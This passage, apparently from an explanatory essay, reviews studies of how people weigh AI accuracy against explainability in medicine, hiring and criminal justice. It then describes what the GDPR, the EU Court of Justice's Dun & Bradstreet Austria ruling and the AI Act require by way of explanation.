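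The researchers then had participants use a slider to choose between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants favoured accuracy, both in a study of 112 people and in a larger one of 1,344. They favoured it more strongly when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions under which people had said explanations mattered most.

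These results show only a modest preference for accuracy. In both studies the average was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers must have favoured explanation. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny. The slider also posed an odd choice, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it can be explained. Nussberger and colleagues admit that mentioning mistakes in their definition of accuracy may have made people value it more. They worry that the public would accept "intellectual debt", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for using answers now and hoping to understand them later, in the cases where hidden faults would do the most damage.

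Two citizens' juries in England gave people more time to think. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 18 people met in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry for five days each in February 2019. They heard from expert witnesses and discussed four uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three systems:

- System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully.
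- System B was as accurate as an expert and could give a partial explanation.
- System C, which used deep learning, was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

| Use | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

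The jurors' reasons are directly relevant to *k*. They thought a stroke patient mainly needs a fast, correct diagnosis, and that doctors don't usually explain how they reached one. A rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and several jurors doubted there was one best person for a job. They were also more worried about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set requirements separately for each field instead of giving everyone a right to an explanation in all circumstances.

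Thirty-six people are a small sample, and the two kinds of scenario also had different kinds of witnesses. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems rather than be assessed by them. The researchers also chose the accuracy levels to give the jurors a clear choice, so the votes don't show how real systems compare.

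A survey in Denmark seems to contradict the juries. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 adults to make 12 choices between imaginary medical AI systems. The systems differed in six features, so the researchers could work out how much each influenced the choices. Whether a doctor had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the total influence, explainability for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8%, and performance for just 6.6%.

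These percentages depend on the options that people saw. In the Danish survey, the least accurate system was as good as a doctor and the most accurate was "significantly better", while explanations ranged from as good as a doctor's to none at all. If some of the systems had been worse than a doctor, respondents would probably have given performance more weight, as Ploug and colleagues acknowledge. But the English jurors could get a full explanation only from a system that was worse than an expert.

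*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Danish survey with 596 people in Singapore and found a similar ranking. A doctor's responsibility had a weight of 31.5%, explainability 27.7% and the quality of the AI's suggestions about 9%. The survey used the same range of performance, so it has the same limitation.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. The AI's performance, which ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist, affected their choices more than any other factor tested. Going from the bottom of that range to the top raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 32.5 percentage points,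 compared with 18.4 points for having a clinician present and 11.1 for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

But more than half of that effect came from avoiding an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Raising the AI to a general practitioner's level added 19.1 points, and raising it further, to better than a specialist, added only 13.4, less than having a clinician in the room. So the American and Danish results are closer than they first appear. People seem to insist that an AI be at least as good as a doctor and, once it is, to care about other things as well. The American survey had no question about explanations, so it can't confirm how much people value them.

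None of these studies gives a value for *k* in percentage points. To get one, researchers could ask people to choose between, say, a system that cures 84% of patients and explains its decisions and one that cures 90% without explaining them, then vary the numbers until the choices were evenly split. The value would probably be different for a kidney transplant and a prison sentence. These choices would only measure how much people want an explanation, so researchers would still need to test a model to learn how likely it is to have a hidden fault.

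### What the law requires

European law gives people some rights to an explanation, but it doesn't say how much accuracy should be given up to provide one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are made entirely by computer and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Ploug and colleagues note that this could mean anything from a sentence saying that a computer was used to a complete account of every step. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the GDPR mentions explanations of particular decisions only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding, although the phrase "right to an explanation" is often attributed to the regulation.

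The EU's Court of Justice clarified the right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually used to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, the agency would have to show it to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

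The judgment doesn't ban black boxes. The court suggested it might be enough to tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can do that with any model by altering the inputs and running it again. Rudin thinks such explanations are inadequate for serious decisions. A statement such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" describes the smallest change that would have worked, but a different change may be easier for a particular person. She also complains that the GDPR doesn't make clear whether an explanation has to be accurate or complete. The court partly addressed this by insisting on an explanation of the procedure actually used, though a lender with a neural network may not know how to describe it truthfully.

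The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring and some predictions of reoffending. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. People who suffer serious effects from a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

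Neither the judgment nor the Act specifies how much better a black box must be. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must state, but they don't have to compare their system with a transparent one. Similarly, American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, whatever kind of model they use. A European or American bank could therefore replace a readable model with a black box that is no more accurate, as long as the bank could still explain its decisions well enough to satisfy the law. Rudin's second mandate would at least require the bank to publish the comparison.
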